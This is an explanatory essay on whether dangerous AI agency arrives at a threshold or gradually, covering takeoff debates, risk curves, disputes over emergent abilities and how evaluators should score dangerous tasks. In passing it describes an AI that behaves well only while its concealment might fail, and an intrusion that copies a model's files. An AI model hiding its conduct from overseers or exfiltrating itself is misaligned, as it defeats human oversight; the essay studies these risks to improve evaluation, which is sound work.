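# Telling threshold onset from gradual onset of dangerous AI agency: which observations count, and for how much

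## What the two views say and what each predicts

AI safety researchers disagree about how AI systems would become dangerous. Some expect threshold onset, in which systems stay more or less harmless until they pass some level of ability or goal pursuit, and become highly dangerous soon afterwards. Others expect gradual onset, in which the danger grows by degrees and small harms come well before large ones. Developers and governments could then learn from early accidents and tighten their controls as they go. If there is a threshold, those early accidents may never happen, so the controls must already work when AI systems reach it.

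The disagreement grew out of an older debate about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, has argued since the 2000s that this passage would probably be sudden. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made the best-known case for continuity in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Their debate was mostly about technical and economic progress, which is related to danger but distinct from it.

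### Capability, propensity and opportunity

An AI system has dangerous agency when it has the capability, propensity and opportunity to pursue a goal over many steps in ways that its operators don't want and that could cause severe harm. *Capability* is what the system can do when it tries, such as finding a flaw in a server's software or copying its own files to another machine. *Propensity* is what it tends to do unprompted. *Opportunity* is what its surroundings allow it, such as tools, accounts, network access and hours without supervision.

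Policy documents draw much the same distinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risk of losing control over AI as depending partly on "control-undermining capabilities" and partly on propensities, meaning how often and why systems use those capabilities. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers adds opportunity. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires developers to consider a model's "affordances" as well as its capabilities and propensities.

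The split is useful because the parts change at different speeds. Capability usually changes over months, as developers train new models, while opportunity can change in an afternoon, when a company connects a model to its payment system. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* rests its whole case against sudden danger on this difference. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) The essay argues that capability belongs to the system, while power depends on the environment that people build around it, and that people can decline to hand power over. That is true, but people can also choose to hand it over. The *Singapore Consensus* points out that loss of control could follow from a deliberate human decision to release a highly agentic system. Someone who watches only capability scores would see no change on the day of that decision.

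### Writing risk as a function of agency

People often run two questions together: how agency changes over time, and how risk depends on agency. A little notation keeps them apart. Let A(t) stand for the level of dangerous agency at time t, treated for simplicity as a single number. Let R(A) stand for the risk at that level, say the chance of severe harm within a year. Risk at time t is then R(A(t)), and the chain rule of calculus gives its rate of change:

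dR/dt = R′(A) × A′(t)

A′(t) is the speed at which agency rises. R′(A) is the extra risk from one more unit of agency at the current level. Risk can therefore rise sharply either because agency jumps or because agency grows at its usual pace through a range where R is steep. A jump in agency does not change the risk if R is flat across the range it covers.

An invented example shows why the shape of R matters. Suppose agency rises by one point a month and risk follows an S-shaped curve, R(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − A₀))), where A₀ is the level at which risk reaches 50% and k sets the steepness. Going from 10% risk to 90% takes about 4.4/k points, which is 44 months if k = 0.1 and a little over four if k = 1. Agency follows the same straight line in both cases, so a chart of agency couldn't distinguish them. But ten months before the midpoint, risk is already 27% on the shallow curve and only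 about 0.005% on the steep one, so people would have seen a good deal of harm by then in the first case and almost none in the second.

A risk curve that looks steep against one measure of agency can look gentle against another. For example, the bend in a plot of risk against hours of work moves when the same history is plotted against the number of times those hours have doubled. Changing the measure multiplies R′(A) by some factor and divides A′(t) by the same factor, so their product, the rate at which risk rises over time, does not change. A claim that risk is "steep in agency" therefore means little without a stated scale, whereas a claim about how fast risk rises per month does not depend on the scale.

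The forum post *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* shows how easily an assumption about R can enter an argument about A unnoticed. It uses the task horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The post treats a horizon of one work-year as the danger level, about a thousand times the horizon when it was written. If the horizon doubles every half-year, a thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, or five years, and getting there in six months would need progress ten times as fast. The arithmetic is correct, but no horizon measurement can show that danger starts at a work-year. If it starts at a forty-hour week instead, the time to reach it falls to a little over two years, starting from the two hours or so that the post's figures imply.

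Nobody has measured a curve for R. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence, lists among the main gaps the difficulty of saying at what level a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that mitigation should be mandatory. The report adds that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand, which would make it hard to recognise when a model had crossed the threshold, even if everyone agreed on where it was.

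### Three meanings of "abrupt"

The disagreement is partly about the word "abrupt", which can mean a break in a trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, calls such a break a "discontinuity". In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an advance counts as a discontinuity if it lifts some measure well above what past progress would suggest, and its size is the number of years the old pace would have needed to reach the same level. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. Such breaks matter most to people who forecast by extending a trend line. They also matter for safety plans in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, because after a large break there is no slightly weaker system to act as supervisor.

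A rise can also be smooth yet too fast for anyone to respond. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. This forecast contains no jump. The important comparison is between the time from the first clear warning to severe danger and the time people need to notice, agree and act. Anyone who writes a law, or sets a test result that obliges a company to stop, should care most about this comparison.

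A smooth cause can also have a sharp consequence, as with the steep R of the previous section. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously can't be reassured by a smooth capability chart and needs evidence about consequences: whether attempts at harm succeed, how serious they are, and what stops them. A sharp consequence can still unfold slowly. With k = 1 in the example above, but agency rising one point a year, the rise from 10% to 90% would take more than four years, in which a government could do a lot if it noticed the start.

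### The arguments for a threshold, and the replies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mainly emphasise sharp consequences. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "probably" and begin with nuclear fission. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. If each neutron has on average slightly less than one successor, the reaction dies out; if slightly more than one, it runs away. At an average of 0.99, one neutron's expected descendants fall to about 0.00004 after a thousand generations. At 1.01, they grow to about 21,000, although the individual collisions are the same. For this reason, their view is not changed by the smooth exponential that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found in the length of tasks AI can complete.

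Fission shows that such thresholds exist. The main evidence offered for one in intelligence is the human brain. It has the same large-scale parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times bigger, and our ancestors' brains grew by small steps, yet humans went to the moon and chimpanzees did not. Christiano replies in "Takeoff speeds" that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, and that a small change can enormously improve a quality that has had little selection behind it. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so it should improve more evenly. AI Impacts makes the same objection and adds that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brains.

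Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small design change did produce a mind that could do a vast range of new things, so at least one route to intelligence contains such a step. I think this shows that such a step is possible, but not where it is for AI. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AI models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. This growth amounts to five successive quadruplings, each as large as the increase from chimpanzee to human brains, and none of them set off a takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know what took humans across the threshold or how far AI is from it.

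Feedback is the other classic source of thresholds. Once AI systems can build better AI systems, each improvement speeds up the next. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, so he expects a visible ramp. Yudkowsky replies that in a chain reaction, the mediocre stage may come only an hour before the great one. AI Impacts observes that positive feedback loops are common in the world but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate it, so there would need to be some special reason for this one to do so. *AGI is not a milestone* describes many bottlenecks to self-improvement, but says it might still cause some discontinuities in impact and recommends early-warning systems for it.

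Large jumps in technology are rare, which counts against all this. When AI Impacts compiled its page, it had verified only about five technological discontinuities larger than ten years of past progress, and knew of several other likely ones. It then went through eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception and found none convincing, though it called the question open. Several of them fail because they rely on a feature that need not produce a jump. For example, developers can copy a finished AI system onto many machines at once, but the copies replace slightly worse software already running there. A simple master algorithm for intelligence might exist, but people have invented many simple things and few of them broke a trend.

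The argument on the list that matters most for dangerous agency is that steady improvement can cross a threshold where the payoff jumps, as when gradually improving boats become able to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if a gun firing at 500 metres a second were a hundred times more useful than a slightly slower one, makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build it, so value for money would not jump much. This reply works only for qualities that somebody pays for. Customers pay for AI that can work alone for long stretches, so that part of dangerous agency may well grow evenly. The reply doesn't cover skill at evading oversight, which no customer pays for, and Christiano himself accepts that features nobody is optimising often change quickly.

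Simon Lermen applies the payoff argument to recent experience in a January 2026 forum post titled "AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress". He argues that coding models improved step by step, yet went from somewhat useful to transformative in the nine months between Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is an impression of their usefulness, not a measurement. He also gives a quantitative example from Andy Jones of Anthropic. Chess engines gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for 40 years, and a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against them in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later.

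Elo ratings give a known R(A), because the standard formula converts a rating gap into an expected score. Moving from an expected score of 90% to 10% takes about 760 points. At 50 points a year, that is fifteen years, not ten, and more than a third of the 40-year climb. Chess is therefore a poor example of a sudden flip, since players had years of mixed results in which to foresee the outcome. Lermen's argument is stronger where danger requires several capabilities at once, because if the last one arrives late, the others have already had time to mature.

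Propensity could also change abruptly. Yudkowsky describes a system that can hide most, but not all, of what it does from its operators. It has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't. A slightly more capable system, sure it can hide everything, loses that reason. A small gain in capability then produces a large change in conduct, and the earlier good behaviour is weak evidence of what follows. This is a thought experiment, but it identifies a point where R could be steep and economic pressure would not smooth it.

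The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He forecasts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, which is still fast. Yudkowsky and Soares say their broader case for alarm does not need thresholds, which only shorten the time to act. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought an AI takeover was possible without a step change in anything, though less likely. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* doubts that settling the matter would change much safety work, since Christiano's continuous takeoff is already far faster than mainstream forecasts. That may be right for long-range research, but it is less plausible for someone deciding what warning to expect from incidents, because the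 amount of warning depends on the shape of R.

### What each view predicts

The strength of an observation as evidence for one view over the other depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under one view divided by its probability under the other. Suppose METR tests a new model and finds that its task horizon is on the existing trend. Someone who expects gradual onset might have given that a 90% chance, and someone who expects a smooth rise in agency to cross a steep part of R would have given it the same chance. The ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so neither person has any reason to change their mind, even after ten more such models.

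The table divides threshold onset by its source because a jump in agency and a steep risk curve produce different evidence. A steep risk curve and gradual onset look alike in the first three rows. Only behavioural tests and incidents can distinguish them, and even that evidence would be less clear if a system hid its conduct. The entry for scores requires a break under several scoring rules because a single rule can create an apparent break. This problem is central to the dispute over "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

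| Observation | Threshold onset: agency jumps | Threshold onset: risk curve is steep | Gradual onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | A break above trend under several scoring rules | Smooth rise | Smooth rise |
| Training runs | Goal pursuit appears within a short stretch of training | Steady change through training | Steady change through training |
| Task horizons | A new model lands far above the trend | New models stay on trend | New models stay on trend |
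| Behavioural tests | Harmful attempts near zero, then common in the next model | Attempts rare or ineffective, then suddenly effective | Frequency and effectiveness rise together, model by model |
| Incidents | Few and minor, then severe with little in between | Few and minor, then severe with little in between | Small harms first, then steadily more serious ones |

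## Choosing a score that neither creates nor hides a jump

Whether an ability seems to arrive suddenly or gradually can depend on the score, the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. Machine-learning researchers worked this out in a dispute over "emergent abilities" that began in 2022. They were arguing about arithmetic and exam questions, but anyone who measures dangerous agency also has to choose a score.

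### The evidence for sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Plotted against model size or training computation, performance stays flat at the level of random guessing, then rises steeply.

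"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) collected dozens of examples from earlier work of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

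A score that stays at chance as models grow can mislead, because it doesn't show how close they are to succeeding. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google later beat chance on the same test with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without the changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

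Wei and colleagues warned that exact match, the score used in many of the tests, could make a build-up of small improvements look like a sudden one, because it gives credit only for a wholly correct answer. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, using cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct text, so lower is better. The loss improved with model size even among small models whose other scores stayed near chance. But they did not think the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because the same flat-then-steep pattern appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also could not use the loss to predict the model size at which a jump would come.

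### How a smooth gain becomes a sharp score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned those doubts into a short derivation. Language models write in tokens, which are chunks of text (take one digit as one token here). Suppose the loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

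Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of getting one token right is p = e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the score demands all of them. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

Raising p to a power keeps accuracy near zero until p is fairly high and then lifts it quickly. A score that counts wrong tokens behaves differently:

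expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

This falls linearly as p rises. Multiple-choice scoring distorts results in another way. A model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so on a two-option question, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1.

Accuracy can accelerate with model size when whole answers are scored but not when individual digits are. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracy on three-digit addition of 1% for a 6-billion-parameter model, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the answer has three digits, each right or wrong independently of the others, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each figure, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The first step is roughly one doubling in size and the second nearly four. Accuracy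 on whole answers therefore rose by about 6 points per doubling and then 19, while accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling and then 13.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also wrote more test questions, because a test of 100 questions cannot measure an accuracy between zero and 1%. On the larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

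"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published BIG-Bench results because other developers' models were not available to test. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores produced a possible jump. In Wei's separate, hand-annotated list of jumps, more than 92% occurred under just two scores, multiple-choice grade and exact match. That figure should be compared with how often BIG-Bench uses those two scores, since a widely used score will show more jumps of every kind. The rescoring of LaMDA is better evidence because it keeps the task and the model fixed. LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer.

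They then deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the success rate rose sharply at a certain size. They got similar results with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

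These experiments show that a score can create a jump, but not that scores created every jump in the literature. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute only some earlier claims, and they say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### A task with fifty steps

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that must complete a chain of actions. In an invented example, a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and four successive models have a reliability per step of 90%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The table gives each model three scores. The log score is the base-10 logarithm of the chance of finishing the task, so −2 means one in a hundred and 0 means certainty.

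| Model | Per-step score | Log score | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | −2.29 | 0.5% |
| Second | 95% | −1.11 | 8% |
| Third | 98% | −0.44 | 36% |
| Fourth | 99% | −0.22 | 61% |

All three columns are correct, but they show different patterns of progress. On the per-step score, progress seems to be slowing, with gains of 5, 3 and 1 points. On the all-or-nothing score, the first model looks useless and the big gains come with the third and fourth. On the log score, the largest gain comes between the first two models, when the chance of finishing rises fifteenfold but is still below one in ten.

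The all-or-nothing column is also the hardest to measure at the low end. A tester who gives the first model 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no success, and would need about 580 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet even if each attempt stopped at its first failure, those 100 attempts would include roughly a thousand individual steps, enough to estimate the per-step reliability with a standard error of about one percentage point.

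It is tempting, then, to measure single steps and multiply. The multiplication assumes that every step is equally hard, that failures are independent and that one failure ends the attempt. Real tasks break all of these assumptions, and the effects are large:

- **Uneven targets.** Suppose a model is 99.9% reliable per step against half its targets and about 80% reliable against the rest. Its average is still 90%, but it finishes 48% of its attempts, not 0.5%, because it nearly always succeeds against the easy half.
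- **Recovery.** Suppose the first model learns to notice a failed step and try once more, with the same 90% chance. Each step now succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of finishing goes from 0.5% to 61%. A score based on first tries would not move.
- **A missing step.** Suppose a model is 99.9% reliable on 49 steps and cannot do the last one at all. Its average is 98% and it never finishes. If its successor does that step 90% of the time, the average rises by less than two points and the chance of finishing goes from zero to 86%.

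In the last two cases the smooth score hides a real jump. The missing step fits Lermen's argument that danger may need several capabilities at once, one of which arrives late. So a tester who replaces every sharp score with an average can make the opposite mistake to the one the mirage paper describes.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

One of Berti and colleagues' objections to the mirage paper is that the plots meant to show smooth growth in GPT-3's exact-match accuracy use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. They are right that such a rise is large. But the two largest GPT-3 models tested had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. With no model in that 26-fold gap, the plots cannot show whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually.

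They also question edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token out of four wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. This concern is fair and applies to smooth scores in general, since partial credit is only useful if it rewards progress towards the result that matters.

Their third objection concerns the "emergence score" that Schaeffer and colleagues took from BIG-Bench to pick out possible jumps. It divides the total rise by a typical step between neighbouring models:

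emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared differences between neighbours)

The score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. According to Berti and colleagues, the mirage paper counts a case as emergent only if the score is above 100. They give the example of four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gap between the highest and lowest results is 85 points, and the differences between successive models are 5, 10 and 70 points, with a median of 10. The score is therefore 85/10 = 8.5, despite an obvious leap at the end. They suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also count as emergent, but their own example falls below that range too.

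The formula is a bigger problem than the cutoff, because the result depends mostly on how little performance varies outside the jump. Five models at 5.0%, 5.1%, 5.2%, 5.3% and 15.5% would score 105, so a gain of about ten points passes even though a gain of 85 fails. The number of models also matters, since 101 models on a straight line score exactly 100. The formula is therefore poor at both finding jumps and ruling them out. The mirage paper depends on it only in part, because the hand-annotated list gave a similar result.

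*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) offers stronger evidence that some abilities really do start late. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the results against pre-training loss (the model's average loss on its training text) instead of size. Models with the same loss performed alike, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in both languages), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and only then began to climb.

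Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability the model gave to the correct option began to rise at the same loss, but the Brier score had been improving before that point. They argue that this earlier improvement did not reflect any knowledge of the answers. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing averages a Brier score of 1.5 if it always gives option A 100%, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. A model can therefore improve its score from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything, so 0.75 is the right baseline for guessing. The models did not beat that baseline until the loss reached the threshold.

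MMLU has 14,042 questions, enough to measure an accuracy near 25% with a standard error of less than half a percentage point, so a shortage of questions cannot explain the flat stretch. The result therefore counts against the view that a continuous score will always reveal early progress. Performance climbed gradually once it had started to improve, so the threshold is a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump. The value 2.2 is specific to these models, because pre-training loss depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens.

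The flat stretch is the worrying part for someone who wants warning of a dangerous ability, because accuracy, correct-choice probability and a properly read Brier score all stayed at chance until performance began to improve. Only easier tests showed that the models were getting better, and nobody could have predicted from them when performance on the harder tests would improve.

Later studies have reached different results. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how many of the facts a model learned. They found sharp transitions as the model grew and as the share of biographies rose, and the transitions persisted when they used loss, a continuous score. Sun and Wang compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But an average over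 many model families can be smooth even if each family jumps, as long as the jumps happen at different model sizes. A single curve can also mislead, because Zhao and colleagues found that runs differing only in random seed can split into one cluster that fails and another that succeeds.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think performance curves are the wrong evidence altogether. In Berti and colleagues' summary, they hold that emergence requires a reorganisation inside the system, after which a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. They propose five signs of it, none of which is a jump on a benchmark:

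- growth in scale makes a new and simpler description of the system possible;
- the system goes through a phase transition as some controlling quantity changes;
- the model compresses its internal representations and makes use of the compression;
- it finds new basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet;
- it generalises across tasks of different kinds.

Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard and note that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise argues that disputes about scores and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. This may well be right as a definition, but a safety tester cannot use the definition to choose a score, because a system that can break into a power company's network is dangerous whether or not its skill meets any of the five conditions.

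### Which score is right when the question is harm

The mirage paper weakens the claim that agency jumps, but it doesn't address the other route to threshold onset, in which agency rises smoothly and the risk curve R(A) is steep. It therefore only partly supports the reassurance some readers took from it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), for example, reported that the paper might let people stop worrying about larger models with unpredictable emergent capabilities.

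The 50-step task is a small example of that second route. If A is the reliability per step, the chance of finishing is R = A^50. Near 90% reliability, one more percentage point raises the chance of finishing by about 0.3 points, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 24 points. If the 50 steps are those needed to break into a company and copy a model's files, an intruder who fails at the 49th has no copy. All-or-nothing scoring then reflects how the attack works, and a researcher who gives partial credit instead is no longer measuring the harm.

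Evaluators therefore need two kinds of score. A *harm score* tracks the feared event in the units in which it does damage. A *warning score* tracks whatever improves measurably while the harm score is still near zero. An all-or-nothing score is often right as a harm score but nearly useless as a warning score.

Some harms are a matter of degree. An AI system that defrauds half as many people does roughly half the damage, so the harm score for fraud should be the amount stolen. A harm score also needs to state the number of attempts it assumes, which depends on how many the system would have the opportunity to make. The first model in the table finishes one attempt in about 200, but someone who runs it 1,000 times against independent targets has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. If defenders would notice the first failure and shut the system down, the chance stays at 0.5%.

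A good warning score can give testers a lot of warning. Suppose the failure rate per step starts at 20% and halves each year. The chance of finishing the 50-step task starts at about 0.001%, which no practical test would distinguish from zero. It rises to 0.5% after one year, 8% after two, 28% after three and 53% after four. A tester with only the harm score would probably see the first successes in the second year, while one who tracked failures per step could have fitted the halving after the first year and forecast the rest of the rise.

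That forecast requires the number of steps, a steady trend and some confidence that no step is missing. Researchers disagree about how much continuous scores help. Schaeffer and colleagues expect them to be better for forecasting, and the arithmetic supports this when success is a product of parts that can already be measured. But Du and colleagues found tests on which continuous scores gave no early sign, and Wei and colleagues could not use their smoothly improving loss to predict when the jump would come. Finding a smooth score after a jump explains the jump but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it. A better test of predictability is to publish the forecast before training the next model.

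### Scoring the same outputs several ways

A tester can put this into practice by keeping every output, including the full record of each attempt, and applying several scores to it. Keeping the model's behaviour fixed means that any difference between the curves comes from the scoring. The work goes in this order:

1. Define the harmful event, what counts as completing it, and how many attempts the system would realistically get. This fixes the harm score.
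2. Break the task into steps and choose a warning score for each kind of step. Report the weakest kind separately, since an average can conceal a missing step. Record whether the system notices its failures and recovers.
3. Work out what a system that knows nothing would score, as with the 0.75 for the Brier score.
4. Set the number of attempts by the lowest success rate that would matter. To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 200 attempts takes about 600.
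5. Include models or checkpoints between the sizes of interest, so that a wide gap does not pass for a jump.
6. Write down the scores, and the size of change that would count as a jump, before looking at the results.
7. Use the step scores to predict the harm score, then compare the prediction with the result.

The sixth step guards against searching for jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000. If chance alone made one combination in a thousand look like a jump, a search through all 88,000 would find about 88.

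The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern for a task with many steps. "Product" means the chance of finishing the task calculated by multiplying the reliabilities of its steps.

| Step scores | All-or-nothing score | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | Sharp rise, close to the product | Ability grows steadily and its consequence is steep |
| Jump on several kinds of step | Jump | Ability itself jumped, if repeated training runs agree |
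| Smooth rise | Sharp rise, far above the product | The system recovers from errors, or is near-perfect on some targets |
| Smooth rise on average | Stays at zero | A step is missing, or there were too few attempts |
| Smooth rise | Smooth rise | Gradual improvement on tasks of this length |

A sharp rise in the all-or-nothing score alone is about as likely in the first row as in the second. Its likelihood ratio between steady and jumping ability is therefore close to 1, and the step scores are needed to tell the two apart. The last row needs care when tests are short. If a system's reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a five-step task rises from 59% to 95%, which looks like steady progress from an already decent level. On the 50-step task, the same improvement takes it from almost never finishing to finishing more than half the time.

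## Comparing training runs, checkpoints and early internal signs

A jump that appears under several scoring rules may still be an accident of one training run. The random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Runs that differ only in their seed can end with different abilities, but most published charts of ability against model size show only one model at each size.

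An invented example shows how misleading such a chart can be. Suppose models of five increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill, and each model learns it either fully or not at all. The chance rises evenly, with no threshold. A developer who trains one model at each size still has a 57% chance of seeing the standard picture of an emergent ability, with failures up to some size and successes at every larger size. If the skill had a fixed threshold within that range, the developer would be certain to see this picture. The likelihood ratio in favour of a threshold is therefore 1/0.57, or about 1.8, which is weak evidence. Now suppose the developer trains a second model at each size, and both sets of runs jump cleanly between the same two sizes. Without a threshold, this would happen only about 9% of the time, so it would raise the ratio to about 11.

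Extra seeds do not help when models are far apart in size, as the two largest GPT-3 models are. Only models of intermediate size could show whether a skill improved steadily across the gap. Comparisons between successive commercial models are even harder to interpret because those models usually also differ in their data and training methods.

### Hundreds of runs at the same size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated training many times at each model size, which most charts don't include. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to count from one number to another and to add long numbers, using 250 random seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition. They then tested the models on longer problems than those in training. The counting models trained on lengths up to 30 and were tested at 60,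 while the addition models trained on lengths up to 35 and were tested at 40.

At many model sizes, the results were split between models that handled the longer problems and models that mostly failed. The shape of a scaling curve therefore depended on the random seed. On the counting task, with the same data and settings, seed 93 produced a curve with a sudden breakthrough and seed 205 produced a nearly straight one. Using one seed for every size does not remove this randomness, because the same seed gives unrelated starting values to networks of different sizes.

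A developer who trains a single model will probably get something close to the most common result for that size, and on addition the most common result jumped at a certain size. But the share of runs that got more than 20% of the answers right rose gradually over the same range, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The one exception was that no model succeeded until the network had at least three layers (or two attention heads, when the researchers varied its width), and then some succeeded very well. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task needs. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone with one run per size would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

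The clusters remained under a continuous score (the highest loss on any single token of the answer), so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them.

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the same researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They repeated the whole process 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most of the models scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. A version three times the size consistently reached that level with only 10%.

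The loss on exam questions also split into clusters at the 10% mixture, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss of the same models formed one smooth group, so a developer could not have used it to identify which models had failed.

Guessing scores 25% on a four-option exam, so a model that scores near zero has failed to produce valid answers. The gap between the clusters therefore mostly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format, though some of it reflects recovered knowledge. The retrained models also stayed below the original model's score.

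These results partly support both sides of the dispute over emergent abilities. Some jumps are real, as Wei and colleagues supposed. Each model either had the skill or lacked it, and the minimum capacity appeared abruptly. Something smooth can still underlie a jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues supposed, but here it was the probability of success across many runs, which rescoring one model's outputs cannot recover.

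This matters for safety because the first dangerous model may not be a typical one. Suppose 10% of training runs at some size would produce a dangerous ability, and ten companies each train one model of that size. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one model has the ability. The company that trained it would see only a sudden jump, while someone who could see all ten runs and the smaller ones before them would see that the risk had been growing for some time.

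### What changes inside a model at the jump

A developer can also look for jumps within a single run by testing its checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints per run. It covers ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and tests simple skills such as continuing a string that appeared earlier in the text.

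Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. When the models learned it varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned earlier on average. In each run examined closely, the probability of the right token stayed very small, then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so a rise between two of them took less than 1% of training.

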